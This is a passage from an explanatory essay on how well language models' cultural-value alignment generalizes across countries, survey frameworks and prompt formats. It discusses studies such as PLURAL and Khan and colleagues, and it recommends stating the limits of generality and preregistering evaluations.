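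In tests on survey answers, at least some models generalize less well to new topics than to new countries. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the four Vicuna and Llama models did clearly worse on new questions than on familiar ones, even for countries they had never trained on. For Llama 3 8B Instruct and the African countries, the match was 0.881 on familiar questions and 0.783 on new ones. The three Qwen models showed little difference.

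### From one framework to another

The most encouraging evidence comes from *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), which used one framework for training and another for evaluation. It started with the Integrated Values Survey and kept the questions about how people ought to behave. Language models then wrote everyday dilemmas for each of 100 respondents per country. Each dilemma had two possible replies, one that fitted the person's survey answers and one that went against them. This produced about 500,000 examples from 20 countries.

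The researchers chose the countries partly by using the Inglehart–Welzel map. They began with the five they planned to test (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe), then repeatedly added a random country from whichever of the map's cultural zones had the fewest. Every zone ended up with two or three countries. The African-Islamic zone got Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Zimbabwe, so the dataset has no Arab country.

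Agarwal and colleagues then trained five versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one for each test country, to prefer the replies that fitted that country's respondents. They tested these models on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, the survey of middle managers. A dilemma might be whether to give bonuses by merit or equally. Another language model scored the replies from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the average on each dimension with the country's GLOBE score.

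The average error fell in all five countries, by between 15.7 percent in Japan and 27.7 percent in India, where it went from 1.304 to 0.943. The paper's summary calls the 27.7 percent an improvement on strong baselines, but the comparison is with the original model. Just telling the model where the user was from reduced the error by 1.4 to 6.3 percent. In India, training on real survey answers also helped more than training on invented Indian characters. About 5,000 examples based on the characters cut the error by 7.0 percent, while the same number based on survey answers cut it by 18.1 percent.

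How much of this was specific to each country is another matter. The five countries' real GLOBE profiles differ from one another by 0.494 on average, but the five trained models differ by only 0.089, or 18 percent as much. India's trained model is still 0.943 away from India, nearly twice the typical distance between two of the countries. (Part of that error may arise because a language model and a manager use a seven-point scale differently.)

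The similarity of the models also limits how much of the improvement for India can depend on training on Indian answers specifically. Suppose the model for Brazil is 0.089 away from the model for India, which is the average distance. India's own model has an error of 0.943, so the Brazilian model's error for India would be at most 1.032. That would be at least 0.272 below the original model's error, compared with 0.361 for India's own model. Training on Brazilian answers would therefore have produced at least 75 percent of the improvement. This is close to what happened in the other study when the prompt named the wrong country.

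Agarwal and colleagues recognize that training reduced the differences between the countries, and they found that a different training method kept 30 percent of the variation instead of 18 percent. They could find out how much each model learned about its own country by also scoring it against the other four.

It also isn't clear how independent the two frameworks are. The surveys questioned different people about different things, roughly two decades apart, but they describe the same countries. Measures of individualism from GLOBE and the World Values Survey correlate at more than 0.8 across countries, so on that dimension the second test largely repeats the first. There would be no reason to expect training to help on a GLOBE dimension that had no connection with the survey answers. A useful report would give, for each dimension, both the improvement and the dimension's correlation with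 the training survey.

The models improved on most of the nine dimensions, hardly changed on gender egalitarianism and got worse on humane orientation. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that safety training may stop a model from giving less egalitarian answers. The models might have got worse on humane orientation because they generalized badly, or because the survey contains little about it.

A second framework also helps only where it has data. Luo and colleagues trained on the World Values Survey and tested on the International Social Survey Programme in 11 countries. Egypt, Ethiopia and Nigeria had no comparable data, so the researchers tested on held-back World Values Survey answers there. Their study therefore can't show whether the method transfers to a new survey in Africa.

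### From the test to real use

Agarwal and colleagues also had 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compare pairs of replies and pick the one more typical of values in their country. The trained model's reply had a 72 percent chance of being chosen over the original model's in India, 71 percent in Japan and 58 percent in Brazil, though the result in Brazil could be chance. Evaluators in India also clearly favored its replies over those of a model trained on a larger set of real people's preferences (62 percent), but evaluators in Brazil did not (52 percent).

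These percentages probably overstate the difference a user would notice, because the evaluators saw only the 36 dilemmas on which the models' scores differed most. They also judged whether a reply was typical, not whether it would help. A couple in Chennai who want to marry against their parents' wishes may need advice that few Indians would call typical. The researchers couldn't find enough people from Malaysia or Zimbabwe on the recruitment site, so no one from either country judged the replies. The automated score is the only evidence for those two countries, where checking it would be most useful.

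A low score can also mislead, because a test can miss an ability that people show elsewhere. In one test of inventiveness, children must bend a pipe cleaner into a hook to reach a reward. Wen and colleagues report that only 2 percent of BaYaka children in the Congo made the hook, while about half of Western children do by the age of seven or eight. But outside the test, researchers saw the same BaYaka children turn pipe cleaners into jewellery and toys.

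Real users also phrase requests in ways that no benchmark anticipates, so it is reasonable to check whether results hold under small changes in format. Khan and colleagues took 180 survey questions and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries. GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries above others when it had to choose, but it always chose "no preference" when that was an option.

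They also tried to steer models towards the views of 15 countries. With a standard prompt, the models were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the countries were from one another. An optimized prompt reduced this to 1.94 times. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the human figures are national averages and a model has to pick one option. On a four-option question scaled from 0 to 1, the options are at 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If a country averages 0.5, even the best choice is 0.17 away, about the typical difference between two countries in this data. A fairer comparison would use the model's probabilities for all four options.

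The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models may well be steadier and easier to steer, so these figures shouldn't be taken to describe AI today. The comparison of countries' own scores on Hofstede's dimensions doesn't have this problem, since it involves no model.

### Stating the limits in advance

To make claims about generalization testable, Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay suggested in *Constraints on Generality (COG)* (2017) that every research article state which populations its findings apply to and why. *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* says this statement should list the features of the participants, materials, procedure and setting that the researchers think the result depends on, the features they think make no difference, and untested factors that might matter.

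The practice has been slow to catch on. *Some culture is hiding in plain sight in research on child development* was still calling for it in 2026. The paper says researchers have an incentive to stay "strategically ambiguous" and write about "children" in general. AI companies have much the same incentive to write about "users" in general.

Some AI papers already include parts of such a statement. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in English and Russian, warns readers not to treat it as a measure of cultural values in general. It also says that its ranking of models is firm at the top and bottom but uncertain in the middle, and that it used only one prompt template. *The Culture Within* compared models with survey data for 43 countries and limits its conclusion to agreement with that one measure.

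For the wedding assistant, an invented statement might read:

> We tested the assistant with 400 people planning weddings, 100 each in India, Japan, Mexico and Nigeria. They were aged 20 to 40, most were graduates, and they wrote in Hindi, Japanese, Spanish or English. We expect similar results for people of the same age, education and language in these countries, however they word their requests. We expect lower success where fewer people are graduates, because non-graduates did worse in all four countries. We do not know how the assistant performs in Tamil or Hausa, or for interfaith weddings, which came up only six times. We did not test legal advice. We chose the countries for variety and make no claim about their neighbours. We will withdraw our claim about Nigeria if 200 similar people there have a success rate more than 10 points lower than in our test.

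The last sentence is the most useful because it lets someone else prove the company wrong. The 10-point figure also has a statistical basis. If the success rate is around 80 percent, the difference between samples of 100 and 200 people has a standard error of about 5 points, so a drop of 10 would be unlikely to come from chance alone.

A statement like this can still overstate how far a result generalizes, because the company decides which differences to call irrelevant. Khan and colleagues recommend registering evaluations in advance, as many social scientists do with their studies. Before testing in Kenya, for example, the company could publish the success rate it expects there, based on its results in Nigeria and the share of Kenyans who are graduates. If the prediction is badly wrong, the company has learned that something other than education separates the two countries.
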